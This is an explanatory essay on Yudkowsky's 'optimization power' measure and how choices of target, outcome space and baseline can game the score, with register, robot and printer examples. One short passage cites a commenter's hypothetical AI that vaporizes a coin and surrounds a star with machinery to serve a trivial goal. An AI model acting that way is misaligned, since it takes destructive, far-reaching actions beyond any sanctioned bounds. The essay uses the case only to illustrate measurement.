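# Can optimization power be measured without choosing the target to fit the result?

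## How optimization power is defined

Optimization power measures, in bits, how strongly a process steers events toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. The process can be a chess program, an engineer or natural selection, and the definition does not refer to its internal workings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed the measure in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, and much of the later work starts from them.

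Yudkowsky's first example is a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to arrange them would make a vehicle. The Corolla is not optimal, because some arrangements would make a better car, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities. Yudkowsky wants to measure how small that target is.

The calculation goes like this. List the outcomes that could occur; this is the outcome space. Rank them from worse to better, ties allowed; this is the preference ordering. Look at the outcome that the process actually produced, and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high. That collection is the target. Now work out how probable it is that an outcome lands in the target when no optimizer is at work, using a baseline distribution, which assigns each outcome its probability in the optimizer's absence. The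 optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(Y ⪰ x)

Here x is the outcome achieved, Y is an outcome drawn from the baseline distribution, and ⪰ means "ranks at least as high as". If there are N equally likely outcomes and k of them are at least as good as x, the formula equals log₂(N/k). A one-in-a-million result therefore has 19.9 bits of optimization power, the figure given on the LessWrong forum's page *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026.

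The formula ranks outcomes by preference and uses the probability of one "at least as good" as the result, which lets it distinguish good results from equally improbable bad ones. If it used the probability of the exact outcome instead, every result in a space of a million equally likely states would score 19.9 bits, including the results of a process that only shuffles.

In an example with eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, where higher numbers are better, a process that reaches X7 scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits because only one state in eight is that good. Reaching X6 scores 2 bits because the target, the set of states at least as good as the outcome, is then a quarter of the space. X4 scores 1 bit because half the states are at least as good, and X0 scores 0 because all of them are. Each extra bit halves the probability of a state at least as good as the outcome. Ties make the steps uneven.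 *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) describes three coin flips ranked by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, two heads score only 1 because half of all sequences do at least that well, and no result scores exactly 2.

Scores add up when the outcomes in two spaces are independent under the baseline. If a process hits a target covering a quarter of one space and a target covering an eighth of another, chance would hit both one time in 32, so the joint score is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. This joint target includes only pairs that are at least as good in both spaces. If pairs are ranked by their total instead, a gain in one space can make up for a loss in the other, and the target is larger. For example, X6 in one eight-state space and X7 in another total 13. Three of the 64 possible pairs reach that total or higher, which gives about 4.4 bits instead of 5.

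In a slightly larger example, a register of 20 bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, all equally likely if nothing interferes. A machine sets the first ten bits to zero and leaves the other ten random. The target is the set of states that start with ten zeros. These states all rank equally high, and all other states rank equally low. The target contains 1,024 states, or one in every 1,024 possible states, so the machine achieves 10 bits of optimization power every time it runs.

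That score does not depend on the last ten bits of the register, however disordered they are. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of disorder from it, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that disorder to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. The world has still become more ordered relative to a ranking of outcomes by the switch alone.

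### Who supplies the inputs

Nobody can compute the score without an outcome space, a baseline distribution and a preference ordering, and these come from different places.

The person measuring chooses the outcome space by deciding what counts as a distinct state and how much detail to include. They also choose the baseline. In a small finite case, Yudkowsky counts states, which treats them as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, meaning one's beliefs about the outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Altair acknowledges how much freedom this leaves, using the example of a rocket carrying samples back to Earth from another planet. One could treat the rocket as equally likely to end up anywhere in the volume of space that contains both planets, or spread the probability only over the paths that its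 fuel allows. A safe landing is less surprising under the second baseline, so the same rocket is assigned fewer bits of optimization.

Yudkowsky and Altair treat the preference ordering differently. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky takes it to be the "implicit or explicit preference ordering" of the process under study, which an observer may have to infer from behaviour. Altair treats it as an input parameter that no mind has to hold, such as "lower is better" for a probe rolling into a crater. He thinks it unfair to rule out any criterion by definition, though he adds that nearly every practical case has one that the process more or less objectively optimizes for. An observer can therefore get the ordering wrong under Yudkowsky's definition. Under Altair's, changing the ordering simply changes the score, so a measurer who picks it after seeing the result can get almost any score.

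### Orderings and utility functions

A preference ordering ranks outcomes without specifying how much better one is than another. It must let us compare any two outcomes, and if A ranks below B and B below C, then A must rank below C. A utility function adds the sizes of the differences by giving each outcome a number. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so it still represents the same preferences if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. These changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility. For example, if the difference between B and C is twice the difference between A and B, it remains so.

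Utilities carry information that a ranking lacks, and this information matters when choosing between gambles. Altair gives an example in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Five states are ranked A < B < C < D < E, and an agent must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. If the states have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gambles are worth 2.4 each. If E's utility were 5 instead of 4, the second gamble would be better, and if it were 3.5, the first would be. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so it can't determine which gamble is better.

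Optimization power ignores how much better one state is than another. The best of eight equally likely states earns 3 bits whether it is slightly better than the runner-up or far better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers this a defect, because intuitively the second best of three outcomes should earn more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky does use a utility function to judge a plan with uncertain results, counting how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high.

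### What the number was for

Optimization power was first used as evidence of an optimizer. Yudkowsky says the score measures how surprised you would be by the event if there were no optimizers around, and that it "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". This has some merit, because if the ordering is fixed beforehand, chance alone reaches a score of k bits with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. For a 10-bit result, that is at most 1 in 1,024.

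Bayesian updating requires more than the optimization score, as a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out. It compares how probable the actual outcome is if an optimizer is present with how probable it is if there is none. The score gives only the probability of a whole range of outcomes, assuming there is no optimizer. The commenter argued that if you know any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, however unlikely it was by chance.

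The score equals the weight of evidence for a suspected optimizer when that optimizer confines outcomes to the target and leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose you suspect a machine that zeroes the first ten bits of the 20-bit register and randomizes the rest. Any particular state in the target has probability 1/1,024 if the machine is there and 1/1,048,576 if it isn't. The ratio is 1,024, or 2¹⁰, so the weight of evidence is 10 bits, the same as the score. In other cases the score can mislead badly. If you suspect a machine that writes zeros everywhere, ten zeros followed by a mix of zeros and ones still score 10 bits, but they rule that machine out.

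The second use is to compare processes. Given the same space, baseline and ordering, a process that scores more bits hits smaller targets. When a process's results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the score over the possible outcomes. A faulty register machine that works half the time and otherwise leaves all 20 bits random would average about 5 bits. Comparisons across different problems are much less reliable. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) denies that the definition can help identify the pace of AI development, arguing that it only expresses Bayesian inference about a vaguely specified kind of process.

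### Effort, efficiency and intelligence

A high score does not mean the result was hard to get. A one-line program that fills the register with zeros scores the full 20 bits for the target "all zeros". If the 20 bits instead encode an answer to a puzzle with 1,024 correct solutions, finding one scores only 10 bits, though it may take a good deal of work. A commenter objected that climbing a single hill seems to take less power than finding the highest peak in a range, even if the two summits are equally improbable. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, while he was measuring the size of the target and leaving aside how well the terrain suits a given search method.

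The score also doesn't account for the resources the process used. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that, judged by power alone, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. In that post, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. This is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed a global ecosystem and an enormous amount of time to do so.

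Dividing optimization power by the resources used seems to work only for comparing systems with similar budgets. Suppose a machine fills the register at random N times and keeps the best result according to some strict ranking of all the states. It earns roughly log₂ N bits, so about 10 bits after 1,024 tries and about 20 after 1,048,576. Its bits per try fall from about a hundredth to about a fifty-thousandth, so by this measure the same blind procedure is some 500 times less intelligent when it runs longer. One participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) replied to a critic that Yudkowsky's measure already includes resources such as processor cycles and memory. This can be true only if the description of each outcome includes the resources the process used and the ordering ranks wasteful outcomes lower.

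Yudkowsky holds that intelligence also requires breadth. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and says he does not equate it with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he cites earlier definitions that partly overlap with his. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's refers to achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and Ray Kurzweil's refers to the best use of limited resources.

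Writers use the term "optimization power" differently. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page from a research group that studies the theory of agents, uses it to mean optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Yudkowsky's number is a total that doesn't account for how long the optimization takes.

### Description length

Disputes about which targets are legitimate involve a second quantity measured in bits, description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify a thing in a fixed language. A million zeros have a short description, while a million coin flips almost always need about a million bits because they have no pattern to exploit. The ideal version of description length is prefix Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing and then stops, in a language where no valid program is the beginning of another. That condition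 keeps the sum of 2^(−length) over all valid programs at or below 1, so program lengths behave like negative logarithms of probabilities and can reasonably be compared with optimization power. Prefix complexity depends on the programming language chosen, and no algorithm can compute it in general, though compression programs give upper limits.

Yudkowsky touches on the idea in both posts. He writes that a message specifying what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let you shorten your account of what happens next by more than the length of the message; otherwise, calling the thing an optimizer has no predictive benefit. Targets of the same size can have different description lengths. "Starts with ten zeros" and "starts with 1011001110" each pick out 1,024 states of the register, and a machine that reliably hits either one scores 10 bits, but the second target has to be spelled out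 digit by digit. The difference in description length is slight with ten digits. In a register of a million bits, with half of them fixed, it could be nearly half a million bits.

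## How the choice of target can be gamed

Suppose 30 coin flips give a random-looking string of heads and tails. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted exactly that string. If we put it at the top of a preference ordering, the flips score 30 bits, the same as if somebody had asked for 30 heads and got them. Altair calls the same problem a paradox in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, a companion to his introduction. He asks whether, if every ordering of states is valid, we could claim that any system was strongly optimizing toward whatever state it ended in.

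Both writers think the question has an answer. The possible answers differ a good deal, and they are easier to tell apart if we lay out the objection as premises and see which ones each answer rejects.

### The objection in four steps

Hold the outcome space and the baseline distribution fixed. The objection then goes:

1. The score of an outcome depends on the target.
2. For any outcome, some target gives it the highest score that its improbability allows.
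3. Nothing in the definition of optimization power rules that target out.
4. So we can learn nothing about the process from the score alone.

Premise 1 follows from the formula. In the space of eight equally likely states, X4 scores 1 bit if higher numbers are better. If lower numbers are better, five states are at least as good as X4 and it scores 0.68 bits. If X4 itself ranks first, it scores 3 bits.

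Premise 2 holds because a target always contains the outcome achieved, so it can't be less probable than that outcome. The score for an outcome x is therefore at most −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the baseline probability of x. An ordering that ranks x above every other outcome reaches this maximum. Every state of the 20-bit register has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so the maximum is 20 bits, whether or not the state is tidy.

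The ceiling depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power an endless search for signs that the coin survived. If the only outcomes are "heads" and "not heads", all of this counts as about 1 bit. Describing the result atom by atom would make the ceiling enormous, but it would do the same for an ordinary coin toss.

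Altair grants premise 3, since he takes any ordering as an input. Yudkowsky wants the ordering to be the process's own, so he could reply that a register filling up at random has no preferences. But the formula provides no way to enforce that requirement. Somebody has to find out what the process prefers, often from the same outcome they are about to score.

A score of 20 bits guarantees only that the outcome had a baseline probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. In a finely divided space, every process produces an outcome that improbable every time it runs.

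People who want to keep the measure can challenge the argument in several ways. They can compare the result with what would have happened anyway, which lowers the ceiling in premise 2 for outcomes that were already likely, but not for others. They can require the score to stay the same when someone relabels or subdivides the outcomes. This qualifies premise 1, since the score may then depend on the target but not on how we describe it. Fixing the target in advance, or inferring it from behaviour, denies premise 3. Subtracting the length of the target's description from the score challenges premise 2, because a target that singles out a random 20-bit string usually takes about 20 bits to describe, which leaves a net score of about zero. Finally, they can stop scoring a single target and count how many different targets a system reaches on request. Somebody else then names the target before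 each run, so the measurer loses the freedom that premise 3 grants.

### Drawing the target afterwards

Suppose the register fills at random and comes out as 01101000111010110010. If we rank that state first and tie all the others for second, the target contains one state and the score is 20 bits. Another run will almost certainly produce a different string, but we can rank that one first instead, so a purely random process gets the maximum score of 20 bits on every run.

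If we had chosen one string as the target before the first run, the same process would have scored those 20 bits about once in 1,048,576 runs. If we had instead ranked all the states beforehand, with no ties, it would have averaged about 1.44 bits per run.

A measurer can also make the process look weak by ranking its output last, for a score of 0, or can rank it anywhere between first and last. By choosing the ranking, the measurer can give any of the register's states any of the available scores.

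A milder version is easier to fall for. Suppose the measurer only uses targets of the form "starts with these ten digits". There are 1,024 such targets, and every possible output belongs to exactly one. The measurer looks at the output above, announces the target "starts with 0110100011", and awards 10 bits. The machine that sets the first ten bits to zero gets the same score, for a target of the same form and size. A measurer who looks at the output first can give the random process this score every time.

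A search for the process's "real" goal can end up fitting the target to the result automatically. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, someone suggested evaluating a system against all possible goals and seeing which one scores highest. For the register, that goal is always "produce this exact string", so the search returns 20 bits for any machine, and the goal it finds only restates the output.

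Whatever a system does, someone could argue that it was optimizing for that exact outcome. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* discusses this problem under the name "trivial optimization targets" and compares it to a familiar argument about choice, that for any sequence of choices there is a utility function which those choices maximize. Dovetail doesn't consider the point a serious challenge, but holds that a good definition has to clear it up. Answering a question under *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair concedes that one can take the path a system followed, declare it to be the ordering, and then declare the system a strong optimizer. He calls this important to address and "also a solved problem".

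*Draft: Detecting optimization* makes the practical argument that we already have a goal in mind whenever we want to measure optimization, and that nobody worries about processes that optimize for random orderings. This seems right for an engineer who tests a machine against a specification. It helps much less with Yudkowsky's original purpose, which was to use the score as evidence that an optimizer is there at all. Observers with that purpose may have no specification, and may need to infer the ordering from the same events they will then use it to score.

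The problem is worse in a continuous space, as Altair points out in a footnote. Any exact state there has probability zero, so an ordering that puts only the final state at the top yields infinitely many bits.

### Padding the space

The measurer can also raise the score by keeping the target fixed and enlarging the set of possible states. Suppose a machine fills the 20-bit register with zeros, and "all zeros" is the unique best outcome. Counting states gives the machine a score of 20 bits. The measurer could instead describe the same hardware as a 30-bit register by including ten extra bits that are permanently zero and that no circuit can change. This description has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states. If the measurer ranks every state that has a 1 among the extra bits below all the old ones, "all zeros" is still the only best state, and the same machine scores 30 bits.

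Every other process on that hardware gains the same ten bits. Even the worst state the register can reach now ranks above all the imaginary ones, so its score rises from 0 to 10 bits. A machine that outputs random digits therefore scores at least 10 bits per run. Choosing the target in advance doesn't prevent this, since we could have written down this ordering a year before the run.

*Draft: Introduction to optimization* defines "relative optimization" as the score of one state minus the score of another. Padding doesn't change this difference as long as both states are real, because the extra ten bits cancel out. It does change the ratio between scores. Before the padding, the all-zeros machine scored twice as much as the machine that zeroes only the first ten bits, 20 against 10. Afterward, it scores one and a half times as much, 30 against 20.

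A measurer who wanted a low score could instead add imaginary states that all rank above "all zeros". About 99.9% of the padded space would then be at least as good as the machine's output, and the score would fall to roughly 0.001 bits.

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* showed how the list of possible outcomes can inflate a score. In outcome A, the laws of physics continue unbroken. In B they break in one way, in C they break in another, and "a zillion" more outcomes follow. Anything that ranks A first then looks like a superb optimizer. If the list includes 1,023 ways of breaking the laws, a falling pebble scores 10 bits just because it obeys them, and each doubling of the list adds about one more. The person who proposed scoring a system against all possible goals had noticed a similar problem. They wrote under *How to measure optimisation power* that the method would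 tend to imply that everyone's goal is to make sure the laws of physics hold, and that everyone succeeds perfectly.

Physics offers a less contrived case. For every path a set of bodies might take, physicists can calculate a quantity called the action, and in many situations the bodies follow the path with the smallest action. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether this "principle of least action" is then infinitely intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition, since it always finds a better path than the commenter could. "Less action is better" is a short and natural ordering that nobody devised to fit a particular planet's path. The score is huge because the outcome space includes all the paths the planet could never have taken.

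The extra outcomes in these examples can't happen, so a baseline that gives them no probability removes the bonus. This doesn't obviously solve a problem posed by Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of the measure. He asked for the smallest prime larger than a million, with an upper limit of either a billion or a trillion. The answer is 1,000,003 either way, but if we count every number within the limits as a possible answer, it scores about 30 bits with the lower limit and about 40 with the higher one.

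Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the objection with a printer. An agent has to print a non-negative integer N, and its utility is −N, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible printouts and the agent scores 33.2 bits. If it can handle twenty, the agent scores 66.4 bits for printing the same 0. The task is no harder, and the score rises only because the agent could have done worse in more ways.

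It is hard to call this cheating in the way that breaking the laws of physics is, because a twenty-digit printer really can print a twenty-digit number. If both printers chose their digits at random, it would also print 0 far less often than a ten-digit printer. Yudkowsky could answer, as he did to the objection about climbing hills, that he is measuring the size of the target and not the effort. That answer is fair only if the number of digits is a fact about the machine and not something the measurer can pick.

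Often there is no such fact to look up. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tyler gave the example of a search for a short program that reproduces the human genome. He thought it probably makes no difference to the search whether the space contains programs smaller than one gigabyte or smaller than ten. But if every string of bits counts as a program and longer programs rank lower, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same result.

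Repeating a task also enlarges the space of possible outcomes. A second commenter on that post considered a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight states, which scores 3 bits. If the robot solves the puzzle twice and the pair of results is treated as a single outcome among 64, it scores 6. The commenter found it odd that working twice should make a solver stronger, and proposed measuring its power by its expected score per run. The 6 bits are correct for the pair, since a random outcome would solve both puzzles only one time in 64. But anyone who reports that our ten-zeros machine achieved 1,000 bits should also say that it took 100 runs.

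Scores that use utilities can also be gamed, even by adding an outcome with zero probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries out a formula that measures every utility upward from the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the expected utility under the baseline comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose the eight equally likely states again have utilities from 0 to 7. The best state accounts for 7 of the 28 units, or a quarter, which gives a score of 2 bits. If we add a ninth state with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, each real state moves up by 1,000 units, the best one's share drops to about an eighth, and the score rises to almost 3 bits. The post warns that the score could instead become arbitrarily low. That doesn't happen here, but the underlying worry holds, because a state that can't occur has changed the result.

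### Splitting the target

The ten-zeros machine, which leaves the last ten bits random, has a target of 1,024 states. Someone who wants to make the machine sound more impressive can split this target into 1,024 targets of one state each. Each of these is a 20-bit target, and the machine takes about 7,700 runs on average to hit them all. They can then claim that the machine can hit 1,024 different targets, each as small as one state in about a million.

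The advertisement is right that the machine reaches all those states and that each has a baseline probability of about one in a million, but it omits that nobody can choose which state comes up. A user who wants ten zeros followed by 1011001110 will get that state about once in 1,024 runs.

Suppose we score the machine against that request, with the named state ranked first and all others tied below it. The machine gets 20 bits on the rare runs when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, an average of about 0.02 bits per run. The score for the original target stays at 10 bits, because "starts with ten zeros" still covers one state in 1,024, however many names we give to the states inside it.

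Whichever of these states occurs, it is still only 10 bits of evidence for the machine. If someone picks out part of the target after a run and scores it at 20 bits, the extra 10 come from looking at the random half of the register and treating its contents as if they had been specified in advance.

Splitting therefore games measures of range, by inflating both the number of targets a system can be said to hit and the narrowness of each. Dovetail's page *Optimization* lists bits and retargetability, which concerns whether a system can be given different goals, as separate measures of an optimizer's strength. To see the difference, the ten-zeros machine can be compared with one that reads a ten-digit request and writes ten zeros followed by those digits. Over a few thousand runs with random requests, both machines would leave the same kind of record, with the same 1,024 states turning up about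 equally often. Only the second machine's outputs would match the requests, and a list of the states it had reached wouldn't show that.

### The marksman and the barn

People often illustrate this kind of cheating with a marksman who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bullseye around the bullet hole. Every shot ends up in the centre, so a spectator who sees only the finished wall learns nothing about his aim. We did the same thing when we ranked the random string first after reading it.

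The analogy of a marksman who paints a target around his bullet hole fits the other moves less well. The marksman can't change the size of the barn, but the person who computes optimization power chooses the outcome space and can enlarge it with outcomes that could never be reached. To imitate the split target, the marksman would have to cover part of the barn with small bullseyes before firing, hit one, and cite its small size as evidence of his skill. An accurate record of when he painted the bullseyes wouldn't expose this, because he painted them before the shot.

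The marksman was also aiming at something, and painting the target around his shots misrepresents what it was. Altair's probe has no aim of its own as it rolls into its crater, so ranking its resting place first can't misrepresent what it was aiming at. The objection to that ranking has to be that it is uninformative.

A target chosen after seeing the result can still be a good one. Suppose somebody flips a coin 20 times and it comes up heads every time. They think of "all heads" as a target only when they see it, yet they are right to suspect the coin. *Draft: Detecting optimization* uses Bayes' theorem to explain why. Altair gives a prior probability of 0.999 to a fair coin and 0.0001 to a coin that always lands heads. The fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of producing 20 heads, while the other coin is certain to produce them. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood makes the always-heads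 coin roughly 105 times as probable as the fair one.

For any random-looking string of flips, one can invent a coin that was certain to produce it. Altair replies that such a coin must have a tiny prior probability. Suppose we divide the same 0.0001 equally among 1,048,576 imaginary coins, one for each possible sequence. Whichever sequence appears, its matching coin started with about a millionth of the 0.0001, and the evidence raises its odds by a factor of about a million. The overall odds that the coin was rigged therefore stay at about 1 in 10,000.

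## Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Padding the list of states raises a score because counting treats every state on the list as equally likely, including states that could never occur. The natural fix is to replace the count with the probability that a result at least this good would have occurred without the optimizer.

An outcome that has no chance of occurring then adds nothing to the target's probability, wherever it ranks. The machine that fills the register with zeros still scores 20 bits if a measurer adds ten bits that never change to the register, and the pebble scores zero for obeying the laws of physics.

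In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the commenter who imagined a zillion ways of breaking those laws proposed this remedy and argued that it is unavoidable. People who try to do without a baseline, the commenter said, end up using one anyway "while pretending it is 'objective'". This seems right. Counting all the states of the padded register assumes that the ten fixed bits come out as something other than zeros 1,023 times in 1,024, which an engineer can see is false by looking at the circuit.

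Armstrong's printers are a harder case. If a printer without its agent prints random digits, printing 0 still counts as twice as many bits of optimization on the twenty-digit model as on the ten-digit one. If both models would otherwise print a random job number between 0 and 999, printing 0 counts as about 10 bits on either. The measure now depends on what the printer would do without its agent, which can at least be observed, rather than on the number of possible outputs.

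However, a baseline does not correct for choosing the target after the outcome is known. Even if the baseline is perfectly accurate, an outcome with baseline probability 2⁻ᵏ still scores k bits when we rank it first after seeing it.

If a process does exactly what the baseline predicts, a measurer who ranks each result first after seeing it gains an average score equal to the entropy of the baseline, −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the baseline probability of x. This is 20 bits for the random register and close to zero for a baseline with two outcomes, one of them nearly certain. The measurer therefore gains little when the description is coarse and the baseline is lopsided, but could gain more by describing the outcomes in finer detail.

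### The room-tidying robot

Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gave an example with such a baseline. He has built a robot that tidies a room, and the room has two possible states, tidy and untidy. His baseline is what he believes about the room if he doesn't put the robot in it. He gives a probability of 2,047/2,048 to untidy and 1/2,048 to tidy. When he puts the robot in, the room ends up tidy, and this counts as −log₂(1/2,048) = 11 bits of optimization.

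He assigns a small probability to the room becoming tidy without the robot. Bayesians avoid probabilities of zero anyway, and a zero here would mean the robot had infinitely many bits of optimization power.

The 11 bits depend only on his uncertainty about the room without the robot, not on any doubt about the robot itself. The surer he is that the room would have stayed untidy, the higher the robot's score. If he halves the chance of "tidy" from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

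Probabilities this small are hard to check. Someone who leaves 100 comparable rooms alone and finds all of them still untidy can be 95% confident that the chance of a room becoming tidy on its own is below about 3%, which supports a score of at least 5 bits. To support 11 bits, they would need about 6,100 untouched rooms, all still untidy.

The robot's score also depends on what we compare it with, even if the room and the target stay the same. Suppose a robot with the same wheels and gripper, moving at random, would leave the room tidy one time in 64. Compared with that, MacDermott's robot scores 6 bits. If an ordinary cleaner would leave the room tidy half the time, the robot scores only 1 bit compared with the cleaner. A salesman could therefore quote the 11 bits we get by comparing the robot with its absence, while a competitor could quote the 1 bit, both using the same target.

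So the baseline, like the target, can be chosen to fit the result. All three figures can be correct, because they answer different questions: what the robot adds to an empty room, what its programming adds to its motors, and what a buyer gains by using it instead of hiring the cleaner. Quoting a number of bits without saying which question it answers can mislead readers.

Changing the baseline can reverse a comparison between two machines if at least one machine's results vary. Suppose a room can be untidy, passable or spotless. A reliable robot always leaves it passable, while an erratic one leaves it spotless half the time and untidy the other half. If the baseline gives "passable or better" a probability of 1/4 and "spotless" 1/8, the reliable robot averages 2 bits and the erratic one 1.5. If those probabilities are 1/2 and 1/64, the reliable robot averages 1 bit and the erratic one 3.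 A change of baseline can't reverse the order of two single outcomes under one preference ordering, because the better outcome's target always lies inside the worse one's, so it is never more probable.

### Candidates for the baseline

Even "without the optimizer" can mean two things. Yudkowsky asks how surprising the event would be if there were no optimization processes. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) reprints a summary of his post that refers instead to how improbable success would be "if that process were not present". Taken literally, the first version also removes the robot's owner and the people who built the house, so there would be no room to tidy. The second removes only the robot, so a neighbour might still come in and clean.

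There are at least five candidates, and each requires something different to produce a number. They can give completely different numbers for the machine that zeroes the first ten bits of the register. The conditions in the last column are invented.

| Baseline | What somebody has to specify | Score for "starts with ten zeros" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over states | A list of states, and how finely to divide them | 10 bits |
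| System removed | Where the system ends, and what happens in its place | 0 bits, if an unattended register resets itself to zeros |
| Null action | A list of actions, one of which counts as doing nothing | 10 bits, if an idle machine leaves random contents in place |
| Random policy | A list of actions and their probabilities | About 1 bit, if the machine picks equally among "clear the first half", "clear the second half", "clear everything" and "do nothing", starting from random contents |
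| Reference agent | Another system, a starting state and a time to look | 1 bit, if the other machine zeroes nine bits and randomizes the rest |

The seemingly neutral uniform baseline gives absurd results if the states are exact arrangements of particles. Suppose someone wants a room to be tidy and a robot to still have one joule of energy in its battery, roughly enough to lift an apple by a metre. If that joule had leaked out as heat, the molecules in the room could have shared it in an enormous number of ways. Under a uniform count of arrangements, keeping it in the battery at room temperature therefore counts as about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of optimization, compared with 11 bits for tidying the room.

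One participant in a discussion of Armstrong's objections suggested addressing this by measuring each system only against the typical output of a slightly simpler one, so that the two share most of their physics. The participant warned that the results of successive comparisons may not multiply together. If B is like picking the best of N options from A, and C is like picking the best of M options from B, C need not be like picking the best of N × M options from A.

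Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the system avoids counting arrangements, but it credits anything that makes a difference with optimization. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan objects to definitions that say a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity would be much lower with the system absent or acting randomly. A screwed-on cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap, yet he thinks the cap is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed. He admits that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, because "rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "optimizer".

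Filan's second example, his own liver, is harder to exclude. It is complicated, and without it he would be dead and earning nothing. It is also hard to imagine anything the liver could do instead that would make him much richer. Still, it seems wrong to say that it optimizes his bank balance. A commenter replied that the cap and the liver are both products of real optimizers, so the definition might pick out things "downstream" of one. Filan answered that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

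These examples are a bigger problem for defining optimization than for measuring it. If an open bottle would keep its water one time in 1,000, the cap scores about 10 bits, which fairly measures the difference it makes. But we can't infer from the 10 bits that the cap is aiming at anything.

Removing the optimizer can also give it too little credit. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a device from the philosophy of responsibility, in which a hidden backup would have brought about the same act anyway. In the example, Filan is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan makes his side more likely to win, even though he is trying to win. If Shin would win nine games in ten, Filan's win counts as only 0.15 bits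 of optimization. Against a baseline of random legal moves, the same win could count as many more.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that if Filan only wants his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin is a shortcoming. On this view, he is optimizing strongly for something else, such as winning by himself. That may preserve the verdict on Filan, but it changes the target after we have learned about Shin.

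Scores that compare the outcome with what would happen if a part were removed also can't be added across parts. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a post about counterfactuals, discusses whether the Bible optimizes the world or whether the credit belongs to the people who wrote it. A commenter replied that credit need not total 100%, because each link in a ten-link chain is fully responsible for the chain holding, so their credit totals 1,000%. Likewise, if the robot is useless without its charger, removing either one leaves the room untidy, so each scores 11 bits, and the two together also score 11.

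With the null action, the system is present but does nothing. For the robot, that might mean standing still. But a robot standing still in the doorway may keep the cleaner out, so an idle robot and an absent one can give different baselines. For an autopilot, it isn't clear which action is null, since holding the controls steady and letting go of them are both ways of not steering.

Using a random policy as the baseline has the advantage of crediting the system only for its choices. A critic commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Counting worlds gives vastly more bits to pressing the first button, though both are equally easy to press. Against a baseline of pressing a button at random, pressing the first button scores only 1 bit. But what a random policy achieves depends on the options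 it chooses among. A robot that picks random motor movements rarely tidies a room, while one that picks at random between the routines "tidy" and "wait" succeeds half the time.

One way to set the baseline is to replace the system with a reference agent. Armstrong remarked that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. The king scores highly if we compare him with having no king, because his decrees would never be issued, but he may score almost nothing if we compare him with an average person on the throne, who would have most of the same power.

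*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, calls such an agent a "measuring stick". Its method for getting a baseline is to pair the agent with the environment, choose a probability distribution over starting states, and calculate how probable each state is at each later step. This gives a separate baseline for each step. If the cleaner comes on Fridays, a tidy room might have a probability of 1/64 on Thursday and 1/2 on Friday evening, so the robot's score for a tidy room would drop from 6 bits to 1. According to the post, there is no obviously natural choice of when to measure.

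Another problem arises if the world is deterministic and the starting state is known, because the reference agent then produces exactly one outcome. Any better outcome scores infinitely many bits, and every other outcome scores 0. The post suggests that long-run frequencies are the closest substitute for probabilities in that case.

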